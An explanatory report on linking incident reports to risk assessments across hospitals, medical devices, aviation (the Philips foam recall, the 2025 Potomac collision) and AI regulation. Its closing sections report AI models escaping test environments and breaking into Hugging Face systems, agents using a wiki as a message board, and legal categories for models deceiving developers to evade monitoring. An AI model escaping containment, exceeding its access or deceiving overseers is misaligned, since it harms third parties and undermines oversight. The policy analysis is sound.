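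At the Royal Bournemouth Hospital, maternity staff reviewed incidents daily and discussed a dashboard of results every month. The service moved into a new building in March 2025, but when inspectors visited in September, managers had not updated the newborn security policy for the new layout, and staff had not practised what to do if a woman arrived in advanced labour at night. Rates of heavy bleeding and severe tears had risen in the two months before the visit, but the service's figures for them were inconsistent. CQC's *The Royal Bournemouth Hospital* (2026) records that the service breached Regulation 17 and acted on the concerns immediately.

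An earlier inspection of surgery at the same hospital found breaches of the rules on governance and safe care. Surgical leaders had done too few checks of their own and did not always clearly understand the risks. Inspectors linked this to problems such as emergency equipment that staff could not always get in time.

Four trusts combined services in 2024 to form Hampshire and Isle of Wight Healthcare. The new trust took so long to settle its structure that it did not always share lessons from incidents in time, according to On the Wight's *CQC inspection flags leadership gaps at Hampshire and Isle of Wight*. Almost 20% of its staff said they would be reluctant to raise concerns because they expected either no action or retribution. The CQC rated the trust's leadership "requires improvement". It gave the same rating to St George's in London, where leaders did not always have clear oversight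 of safety risks (CQC, 2025).

### The Stafford Hospital inquiry

In the best-known English example, the trust that ran Stafford Hospital began cutting more than 150 posts in 2006 to save money. Robert Francis's public inquiry found in 2013 that the board had not properly assessed how the cuts would affect patients.

Nurses filed incident reports about short staffing and poor care. One of them, Helene Donnelly, filed about 100 from the emergency department. The reports gave managers evidence about the risk the board had failed to assess, but no one reassessed the cuts in response. Many staff heard nothing back and stopped expecting a response.

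Francis recommended that staff who report an incident should be told what action followed, or why there was none. This would help the board as well as staff, because managers who had to explain why they took no action would first have to decide not to act, and auditors could then check that decision.

### How ISO 14971 reopens a device's risk assessment

Hospital regulations do not specify how a report should change a risk assessment. For medical devices, the international risk management standard ISO 14971 sets out the steps. Under the standard, the manufacturer keeps a risk management file for each device, containing the hazards, the estimated risks, the controls and the evidence that the controls work.

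Once the device is on sale, the manufacturer must collect information about it, including complaints from users, and consider whether:

- there is a hazard that nobody had recognised
- a risk it had accepted is no longer acceptable
- the device's overall risk still compares well with its benefits
- the state of the art has changed, for example because safer materials are now available.

If the information matters for safety, the manufacturer must review the file and decide whether to reassess the risk. It must also consider whether to act on devices that customers already have, and record its decisions. A complaint handled this way becomes a linked report.

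To estimate how likely a harm is, manufacturers often split the probability in two:

probability of harm = probability of a hazardous situation × probability that it leads to harm.

Suppose an invented breathing machine has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing particles into its air tube. Particles harm one in ten of the patients who breathe them in. The manufacturer assumes that every patient uses a filter, and that the filter fails one time in 100:

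0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million per year.

Then a complaint arrives from a patient who has no filter. The manufacturer checks and finds that only 60% of patients use one. The share of patients exposed when a machine releases particles is therefore 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.406, and the risk is

0.001 × 0.406 × 0.1 = 0.00004, or about 41 in a million per year.

One complaint has raised the estimate 41-fold, although machines release particles no more often than before.

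### What US rules require since February 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced most of its quality rules for medical device manufacturers on 2 February 2026. The new rules incorporate ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems. Manufacturers must investigate each complaint or record why they did not. They must also decide whether to report the problem to the FDA and whether to take corrective action.

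Corrective action means finding the cause, acting without undue delay, making sure the fix does no damage, and later reviewing whether it worked. ISO 13485 also makes user feedback a potential input to risk management. US law does not require manufacturers to use ISO 14971, but ISO 13485 refers to it as guidance and most manufacturers follow it.

The FDA's old rules mentioned risk analysis only once, in a paragraph on checking a device's design. The new rules apply risk management throughout the quality system. They also let inspectors read a manufacturer's internal audits and management reviews, which manufacturers could generally withhold under the old rules, so an inspector can now check whether a problem reached senior managers and what they decided.

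### The complaints about Philips Respironics foam

Philips Respironics made ventilators and machines that help people with sleep apnoea breathe at night. Many contained polyurethane foam to reduce noise. In heat and humidity this foam can break down, and patients may then breathe in particles or gases. On 14 June 2021 the company announced a recall, which Philips (2021) described as voluntary. The recall covered more than 15 million devices.

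FDA inspectors examined the company's factory in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, between August and November 2021. FDA (2021) lists eight observations, which are the inspectors' findings and not a final ruling. They include several very different counts of the evidence:

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Over 222,000 | Complaints since 2008 containing any of eight words, including "foam", "particles", "airway" and "black" |
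| Over 175,000 | The part of that total from 2008 to 2017 |
| 1,254 | Complaints from 2014 to April 2021 that the company confirmed were related to foam breakdown |
| 110 | The part of those from 2014 to 2017 |
| 17 | Cases in the company's 2018 hazard evaluation |
| 3 | Reports about its Trilogy ventilators that the company found in an FDA database in 2021 |

Citeline's *'A Very Broad Search'* (2021) reports Philips's objection that the FDA had greatly overcounted complaints. The objection had merit, because a search for "black" or "airway" will find many complaints unrelated to foam. The confirmed complaints equal only about 0.6% of the larger total, which is not a count of foam failures.

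But the company's own counts were too low. Its list of 1,254 left out 7 of the 17 cases it had accepted in 2018. At least 14 of those 17 had also led to formal device reports, yet its database search found only three. The inspectors' main criticism holds even with the smallest figures, because the company had received enough complaints by 2015 to start laboratory tests.

### What the company did as evidence accumulated

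| Date | What the company learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2015 | Complaints described crumbling foam, and another Philips business began replacing the affected part in its own market | No investigation or risk analysis |
| August 2016 | The foam supplier confirmed that breakdown was likely, and tests showed poor resistance to heat and humidity | No risk analysis |
| April–June 2018 | Customers had returned ventilators with degraded foam, and at least one had failed | Rated harm "unlikely", told technicians to replace the parts during maintenance, and closed the case without a formal corrective action |
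| August 2018 | More tests confirmed the cause | Kept the foam in the Trilogy design |
| May–June 2019 | Four sleep apnoea machines came back with degraded foam | Opened a formal corrective action |
| January 2020 | Senior managers discussed the foam, and did so again at every later review | No further corrective action until April 2021 |
| July 2020–January 2021 | Assessments found that the degraded foam could be toxic and might cause cancer | Announced the recall in June 2021 |

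The FDA lists 14 tests and assessments between April 2016 and January 2021 that the company followed with either no risk analysis or an inadequate one. Several had clearly identified the danger, including one in December 2020 that described the degraded foam as a "significant biological risk".

At Cork, radiation safety reports had not reached the executive board. At Philips, the head of the business and the head of quality attended every review meeting, so better escalation alone would not have solved the problem there. The meetings needed to end in a decision to change the device or accept the risk, recorded with a name and a reason.

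### What the 2018 hazard evaluation left out

The hazard evaluation counted 17 cases and covered only Trilogy ventilators, although the company's sleep apnoea machines contained the same kind of foam. The company's later analysis found 30 confirmed complaints about Trilogy devices from 2014 to 2017 and roughly 80 about other machines.

The risk assessment also assumed that patients had healthy airways and lungs. The company reasoned that the nose, throat and lungs would trap any particles and clear them out. But people who need a ventilator often have damaged lungs, and some breathe through a tracheostomy, an opening in the neck that bypasses the nose and throat.

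The evaluation assumed that a humidifier or bacterial filter would stop the particles, but the ventilators work without either, and patients did not have to use them. As in the invented filter example, the error was to rely on controls that might be absent.

Finally, the score broke the company's own rules. If harm had already occurred, staff could choose the lowest probability levels only for an isolated incident, and had to explain in detail why it would not happen again. The FDA did not accept that 17 cases were isolated, and found no such explanation. No one had checked whether replacing the parts during maintenance solved the problem. The inspectors also said the company should have reported this correction to the FDA, but it had not.

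The recall was under way in August 2021 when another model, which used silicone foam, failed a test for harmful gases. The inspectors found no risk analysis of that result either.

### What followed for Philips

The FDA classed the inspection as "Official Action Indicated", the most serious of its three grades, according to RegDataLab's *Philips Respironics, Inc*. In April 2024 Philips agreed to a court order that stopped it from selling most new sleep and breathing machines in the United States until it met the FDA's conditions. That month it also agreed to pay $1.1 billion to settle injury and medical monitoring claims, without admitting that the devices had injured anyone.

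How much harm the foam caused is disputed. Philips tested it further after the recall and concluded that the foam in its most common sleep apnoea machines was unlikely to cause appreciable harm. The FDA said in 2023 that this testing was inadequate. Even if Philips is right, it did not have those results in 2018, when it rated harm as unlikely by assuming that users had healthy lungs and optional filters.

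### How common are these failures?

These cases show how reports fail to change risk assessments, but not how often, because regulators tend to visit places where they already suspect trouble. The CQC inspected surgery in Bournemouth because it had concerns, and CQC (2025) says that an incident partly prompted an earlier assessment of surgery in County Durham. The FDA went to Murrysville because of the recall.

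Broader reviews were more favourable. CQC's *National review of maternity services in England 2022 to 2024* found that most services managed incidents well, but that overstretched staff left a significant number unreported. Eight of the 14 Irish radiation inspections that HIQA published in February 2026 found high levels of compliance, but HIQA again listed incident reporting among the areas that needed more attention.

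Inspections can also miss failures. County Durham's leadership kept its "good" rating while the operating theatres had no call bells. US hospitals passed inspection in the years when the Inspector General found that they recorded only one in seven harm events.

A regulator could estimate how many hospitals regularly fail to connect incident reports to their risk registers by choosing hospitals at random and tracing a random sample of reports at each one. If it visited 30 hospitals and found that 12 of them (40%) regularly failed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 59%. That range is wide, but it would be a better estimate than any number of inspections prompted by complaints could provide.

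## The 2025 Washington midair collision and the near misses reported before it

On the evening of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 64 people on the airliner and the helicopter's three crew members died. The FAA, which runs US air traffic control, had better evidence about near misses than most hospitals have, because pilots and controllers had reported them for years and radar had recorded how close helicopters and airliners came to each other.

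### How the aircraft collided

The helicopter was flying south on Route 4, a charted helicopter route along the east bank of the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet. The airliner, PSA Airlines flight 5342, was heading for runway 1 until the controller asked its pilots to use runway 33, whose approach crosses Route 4.

The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for "visual separation", which made the helicopter crew responsible for keeping clear of it. He was probably looking at a different airplane. About 17 seconds before the collision the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and the crew missed the instruction.

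A helicopter at the charted limit of 200 feet over the east bank would pass only about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal approach to runway 33, according to a news release from the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator (NTSB, 2025). The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter's altimeter probably read about 100 feet too low, so the crew believed they were under the limit.

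In *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, the NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the FAA, which had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, had not regularly reviewed its routes and data, and had not acted on recommendations to reduce the risk. The air traffic system also relied too much on visual separation. The NTSB listed further causes: the helicopter crew did not keep clear, one controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, and the Army had not made sure its pilots knew about altimeter errors.

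### What each system had recorded

The counts below come from the NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). Some cover periods that extend past the accident, because investigators collected much of the data afterwards.

| Source | What it recorded near the airport | Period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | 85 close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Feb 2020–Oct 2024 | 18 a year |
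| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Mar 2013–Mar 2024 | 8 a year |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | 26 close calls between airplanes and helicopters | Jan 2011–Aug 2023 | 2 a year |
| Army near-miss reports | None | Oct 2019–Feb 2025 | 0 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend, picked up by ground receivers | 366, caused by any kind of aircraft | Apr 2023–Mar 2025 | 15 a month |
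| The same instructions, from airliners' own recorders | 78, caused by helicopters | 2021–2024 | 1.6 a month |
| Radar: within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 encounters between airliners and helicopters | Oct 2021–Dec 2024 | 390 a month |
| Radar: within 500 feet | 348 encounters with helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 | Jan 2018–Feb 2025 | 5.6 a month |

The first three rows may overlap, since a pilot and a controller can report the same event. The Board therefore concluded only that people had reported more than 18 close calls a year. The reports described several problems that were also present in the accident, including helicopters flying above their altitude limit and one controller doing two jobs. One pilot landing on runway 33 had changed course about 400 feet above the ground to avoid a helicopter.

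The figure of 15 cockpit instructions a month includes encounters with other aircraft as well as helicopters. Analysts could confidently identify the other aircraft in only 123 of the 366 cases, and 56 of those were helicopters, nearly all flown by police or medical operators. The average of 5.6 encounters a month does not match the stated period of 86 months, over which 348 encounters would average about four a month. It does match 62 months of data.

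In a separate analysis, 260 of 523 helicopter flights on the northern part of Route 4 between January 2024 and January 2025 went above the altitude limit at least once.

### What the 15,214 figure means

The Board announced this figure in March 2025, six weeks after the accident. Michigan Public (2025) reported it alongside the 944,179 airline operations in the same period. The Washington Times (2025) misdescribed the events as "near collisions", and TribLive misdescribed them as alerts that airliners had received.

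The encounters were identified from radar data, and most were probably not near misses. They included aircraft up to a nautical mile apart, which is more than 6,000 feet, and a helicopter pilot who can see an airliner may legally pass much closer than that. Radar does not show whether the pilot had agreed to visual separation. Only 85 of the encounters, or 0.6%, were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

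Price told the Board that the first estimates conflicted with later ones because the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. Analysts used different distances, years and groups of aircraft. The 15,214 events over 39 months average 390 a month, so those two figures are the same finding. Under the strictest definition, the same data give 2.2 a month, nearly 180 times fewer. Either monthly figure could be useful for following a trend if analysts kept the definition fixed.

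### Why the risk assessment did not change

FAA software scanned radar data for risky encounters and sent the worst to reviewers. Between June 2022 and May 2025 it sent them 874 from the Washington area. The reviewers classed none of these as a near midair collision, according to NTSB chair Homendy's testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. They judged each encounter separately and looked mainly for broken rules. Visual separation is legal, so a helicopter using it could pass very close to an airliner without breaking a rule. Reviewers also did not normally search for voluntary reports, which might have shown that a pilot had been alarmed.

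Reviewing events together reveals patterns that no single event can show. Of the 78 cockpit instructions that helicopters caused, two-thirds came at night, and in over half the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit. A map of radar encounters shows clusters, including one around the collision site. The FAA introduced a process in 2022 that included this kind of analysis, but withdrew it for revision after three months. When the Board finished its report in January 2026, the FAA still had no date for using the process nationwide.

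No organisation outside the FAA had all the relevant information. PSA Airlines could see its own pilots' reports and cockpit alerts, but not the FAA's radar counts. The alerts were also incomplete, because the airliners' collision-avoidance system gives no instructions to climb or descend below about 900 feet on approach. The FAA's data-sharing programme had used these alerts to identify some risk near two bridges farther from the airport, but the alerts could not reveal the danger where the aircraft collided.

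Helicopter operators often did not know that they had triggered an alert in an airliner. One changed its procedures when it found out.

The Army did not take part in the data-sharing programme, and its own reporting system contained 24 near misses from other places but none from the Washington area. Pilots in the brigade involved had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. They told investigators they felt comfortable raising concerns, so fear does not seem to explain the lack of reports. The Army also had no programme for checking helicopters' recorded flight data, which could have revealed the altitude problem even if nobody reported it. Military flights made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport, so the absence of Army reports was a reason to examine the reporting system.

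FAA rules required a review of every helicopter route chart each year, but the agency could not produce a record of any such review for Washington. A reviewer who compared Route 4 with the approach to runway 33 could have found the 75-foot gap without reading any incident reports.

After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, close to the site of the later collision, controllers at the airport formed a working group and proposed moving Route 4 east, over a motorway. One member recalled being told that the route had to stay where it was for security or continuity of government. The Board found no written record of the proposal or of a reply, so this account relies on members' memories.

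In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including the place where the aircraft later collided. The FAA's charting office declined because its rules allowed hotspots only for movements on the ground. The decision left open whether the risk was acceptable and who had the authority to accept it.

A former safety analyst at the tower told investigators that managers had discouraged reporting because it made the tower "look bad", and that she had suffered retaliation for raising concerns. Other controllers said they were comfortable reporting. Both accounts could be true, since people may report isolated events freely but avoid criticising how their managers run the tower.

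### Could an analyst have seen the risk in 2023?

Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the US Transportation Department, called the FAA's failure to act on the data a "shocking dereliction of duty", according to The Journal's *NTSB urges ban on some helicopter flights at Washington airport*. But after an accident, people can easily pick out the warnings that mattered and forget the thousands of others. Helicopter close calls made up only 0.5% of the 16,116 voluntary reports that airline pilots filed about the airport between 2020 and 2024.

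The most familiar measure, the rate of alerts telling airliners to climb or descend, missed encounters below 900 feet and made Washington look safer than average. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners near Washington received 13.9 of these alerts per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The FAA's own analyses did not single out Washington either, but they combined all aircraft, which obscured the helicopters.

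Asking about the routes themselves would have produced a much shorter list. The FAA publishes nine helicopter charts. Most of the routes on them have no published altitude, and the altitudes that are published are above 1,000 feet, except on the Washington and Los Angeles charts. An analyst looking for low routes near airport approaches would therefore have started with those two charts. That list could be incomplete, because controllers assign the altitude on most other routes and may send helicopters close to airliners there too.

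The analyst could then have compared the gap on Route 4 with the errors that the rules allowed:

- planned vertical gap at the east bank: 75 feet
- permitted deviation from the intended altitude: 100 feet up or down
- possible altimeter error within permitted tolerances: more than 100 feet.

Either error alone could eliminate the gap, so the altitude limit was not a reliable control. Safety depended on pilots seeing the other aircraft or controllers noticing the conflict. Radar data from earlier years could have shown how often helicopters exceeded the limit.

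Someone might have objected that no airliner and helicopter had collided there since the FAA published the first route chart in 1986. But 37 years without a collision is weak evidence. If collisions happen at random at a constant rate, the upper 95% limit on that rate is about

3 / 37 = 0.08 a year, or one in 12 years.

The controllers' hotspot proposal is the best answer to the charge that the risk is only clear in hindsight, because they identified the place before the accident. They also marked two other places, and the proposal did not show which of the three was most likely to have a collision. An analyst in 2023 could not have predicted the accident or calculated a reliable probability for it, but had enough evidence to rate the altitude limit as ineffective and ask a senior manager for a decision.

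The FAA could have closed that part of Route 4 whenever airplanes were landing on runway 33. This would have affected relatively few flights, since only about 7% of airplanes landing from the south used that runway in 2023. Controllers already held some helicopters back until an airliner had landed, but no procedure required it.

### What the FAA has changed

FAA officials acknowledged at the Board's 2025 hearing that the agency had missed signs of the risk. In May 2026 the FAA admitted failing to act on warnings, according to Insurance Journal's *FAA Admits Failure to Act on Warnings Before Jet-Copter Collision* (2026).

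The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport immediately after the accident and removed the dangerous section of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. The Board judged that this went further than its urgent recommendation. In March 2026 the FAA suspended visual separation between helicopters and airplanes at major airports, citing two recent incidents. One was a near miss between an airliner and a police helicopter near San Antonio, which means that this time a near miss helped to change a safety control nationwide.

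According to the FAA's *Timeline of Actions Since DCA Midair*, the agency began reviewing other airports with heavy mixed traffic in February 2025. Its analysis of helicopter routes, published that April, used radar data, cockpit alerts and near-miss reports but left out Washington. By January 2026 the FAA said it had analysed Washington separately, but it had not given the Board the results.

The Board made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). These are the ones that deal most directly with the use of reports and data:

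| Problem | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| No standard definition of a close encounter | The FAA should define one and publish a database of encounters |
| Operators did not know about their own near misses | The FAA should notify everyone involved while the data are still available |
| No evidence of route reviews | The FAA should make sure the yearly reviews happen, and require vertical separation between helicopter routes and airport approaches |
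| Safety work left out other organisations | The Transportation Department's inspector general should audit data sharing at every air traffic control facility |
| The Army did not know about the risk | The Army should monitor helicopters' flight data and ask pilots why they do not file reports |

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told the Senate on 19 May 2026 that the agency was making progress on 19 of 35 recommendations, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Administrator Bedford Updates Senate Commerce on Post DCA-Crash Safety Improvements* (2026). The 35 appear to include the two urgent ones from 2025. AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026) reported that the agency had completed only a few, and that it was unclear whether the Board would accept its approach to many of the others. The Air Current found that the FAA had not said whether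 it would carry out some of the recommendations as the Board asked.

"Progress" may not mean that the FAA will carry out a recommendation. In 2016 the Board asked the FAA to use two earlier midair collisions as examples in controller training. The FAA gave controllers other training and considered the matter finished. In 2023 the Board closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action".

The FAA planned to update its helicopter charts by 29 October 2026 and publish stricter rules for designing routes in December. Congress could make some of the changes compulsory. In February the Board objected that the ALERT Act, a House proposal, left out many of its recommendations in the version introduced (NTSB, 2026). A House bill text dated April has sections on close encounters, notification and yearly chart reviews (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House and Senate had not agreed on a bill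 by 27 July, when Homendy urged them to enact all 50 recommendations (de Vries, 2026).

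## What AI developers and deployers must report, and whether it must change their risk assessments

The European Union began requiring AI companies to report serious incidents in August 2025, and California did so in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended such reporting to the state's governor because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious harm. These laws are much newer than the rules for airlines and nuclear plants, and they leave more of the steps between a report and a risk assessment to the companies.

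The EU's AI Act calls a company that develops an AI system or model a "provider" and an organisation that uses one a "deployer". It has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants, and for the most powerful general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only developers of "frontier" models, which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. This was the position in December 2026:

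| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most powerful general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Yes | No; from January 2027 |
| Who reports? | The provider; deployers must also pass on what they learn | The provider | The developer | The developer |
| To whom? | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
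| What is reportable? | Serious harm | Serious harm; a voluntary code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Three kinds of harm, and some deception by a model | The same as in California |
| By when? | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Must the report reopen the risk assessment? | Yes | Under the code, if it undermines the case that the risks are acceptable | No | No |
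| Must anyone audit that link? | No specific audit | The code requires assurance of risk management in general | No | No |

### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act's strongest link between incidents and risk assessments is in rules that don't yet apply. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed most obligations for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Articles 9, 17 and 26 are among the postponed rules. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they cover only high-risk systems, so they probably have little practical effect before those dates.

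A hypothetical case shows how the five articles should work together. A gas company uses AI software to control the pressure in its pipes. The software misreads a sensor, the pressure rises, and an explosion kills a resident.

1. Under Article 26, the gas company must monitor the software and immediately tell the provider and the authorities about the death.
2. Under Article 73, the provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes or suspects that the software contributed, and within 10 days of learning of the death. The limit is 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for most other incidents. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* explains that a provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.
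3. The same article requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action.
4. Article 72 requires the provider to collect data on how the software performs for all its customers. Spain's AI regulator advises providers to turn such data into indicators with automatic alerts, according to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*. These could show whether the software misreads sensors elsewhere.
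5. Article 9 requires the provider to use these data when it evaluates the software's risks, which it must do throughout the software's life. Article 17 requires written procedures for risk management, monitoring and incident reporting.

This resembles the cycle in the ISO standard for medical devices. If an engineer had noticed the pressure and closed a valve in time, the provider would not have had to file an incident report, but the near miss could still have reached the risk assessment. Under Article 26, a deployer with reason to think the system presents a risk must warn the provider and the authorities, and the monitoring data should also show the fault.

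Many systems may be exempt from these rules. A high-risk system already in service on the start date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. A gas company that installs the software in November 2027 and doesn't change it might never be subject to the rules.

### General-purpose models and the EU code of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The article does not expressly require a provider to reopen its risk assessment after an incident.

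A voluntary code of practice fills part of this gap. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have done so. A signatory sends the AI Office a "Model Report", which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. Under Measure 7.6 it must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The code's examples include:

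- changes in what the model can do or how people use it
- serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one
- evidence that the company's tests were less reliable than it had thought.

A near miss at one company can therefore require another to reconsider its own model. In 1974, no such rule required other airlines to learn from the crew that narrowly missed the mountain. The weakness is that each company judges for itself whether an event has "materially undermined" its case. As a partial safeguard, signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months.

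The code also divides responsibility for risk within the company. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission department that oversees AI policy, describes four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These are close to the Three Lines Model that internal auditors use. Whoever provides assurance could trace incident reports to the risks they affect, but the code does not specifically require this.

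### How the definitions treat near misses

Public databases of AI incidents tend to define an incident more broadly than laws do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of mostly media reports, includes events that nearly caused harm. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm: death or serious injury to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

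California's "critical safety incident" covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

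The fourth category covers deception even when it causes no harm, but excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. New York's law originally used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The state has since replaced that with California's definition.

The differences are easier to see with invented events:

| Event | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California? |
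|---|---|---|
| AI software lets gas pressure rise, and an explosion kills someone | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | No, if it does not use a frontier model |
| The same fault, but an engineer closes a valve in time | No | No |
| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, and nobody is injured | Yes, under the code, within five days | No |
| A frontier model in ordinary use deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, which makes a catastrophe materially more likely | Not unless serious harm follows | Yes |
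| The same model does this in a test designed to provoke it | No | No |

Neither law would lead to reports of most of the events that make near-miss reporting useful in aviation. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for recording AI near misses. A company can record them voluntarily, but a regulator that receives only reports of harm cannot see a pattern in the near misses that preceded it.

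SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to revise its risk assessment after a reportable incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and describe what would lead them to update it, but they can choose whether that includes every serious incident. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

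### The first incidents reported under the EU rules

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that similar ones in future may not be.

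The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt the Act covers such incidents. A Commission official thought it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. If the experts are right, companies could keep quiet about some of their most informative near misses, because dangerous behaviour may first appear in testing.

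Another case shows how hard it can be to say what counts as one incident. Between May and July 2026, agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), and the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report.

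A company could count this as one incident or as thousands. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) had warned in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidelines for high-risk systems assumed an incident involves one system and one event. Those guidelines would not have applied to this case, but the same assumption would make it hard to report harm that develops through many small interactions.

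OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv describes this as a failure to report, but notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

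By October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, but it had not announced a breach of the Act. Either company may have updated a Model Report without the public knowing, because companies send the full reports to the AI Office and the code requires them to publish a summary at most.

### Ratings that changed at Anthropic

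Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes reports on the risks from all its models together. Its safety policy calls for one every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The second, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August and is the clearest public evidence that incidents changed an AI company's stated risks.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an analysis by a security blogger, identifies two ratings that got worse. The first was for "misalignment", which means that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". The newsletter AI/TLDR (2026) describes this as an adjustment for uncertainty and reports that Anthropic pointed to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

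The second was for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. For eleven months, Anthropic had missed a gap in a classifier, software that detects dangerous material. After discovering the gap, it revised its earlier rating. It had based the old rating on the assumption that a control worked, as with the emergency cupboard in the invented hospital. The gap lasted longer than the six months the report covers, so Anthropic's previous report probably relied on the same faulty control.

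Anthropic also found incidents by searching its own records. Like a hospital's review of patient records, this search did not depend on anyone having filed a report. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic rechecked more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three in which Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. These three cases may be among the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating.

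Three in 140,000 is about one run in 47,000. If the runs were independent and similar, the 95% confidence interval would be about one in 226,000 to one in 16,000. But a model in a properly isolated environment could not have reached those systems, so an analyst should also calculate the rate among the runs that had an internet connection. That rate could be much higher, and it is a better estimate of the risk if the isolation failed again.

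The August report also describes Anthropic's changes to its safety policy, including new thresholds for AI that automates research and for AI that helps to develop new biological or chemical weapons. These changes aren't evidence that an incident prompted them, because companies also revise thresholds when their models become too capable for the existing tests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best tests of automated research had become too easy to show differences between models.

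### Controls that changed at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about changes to its controls than about changes to its risk ratings. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for risky work and a two-week pause in part of its training. The company also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at or above a set capability level can use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

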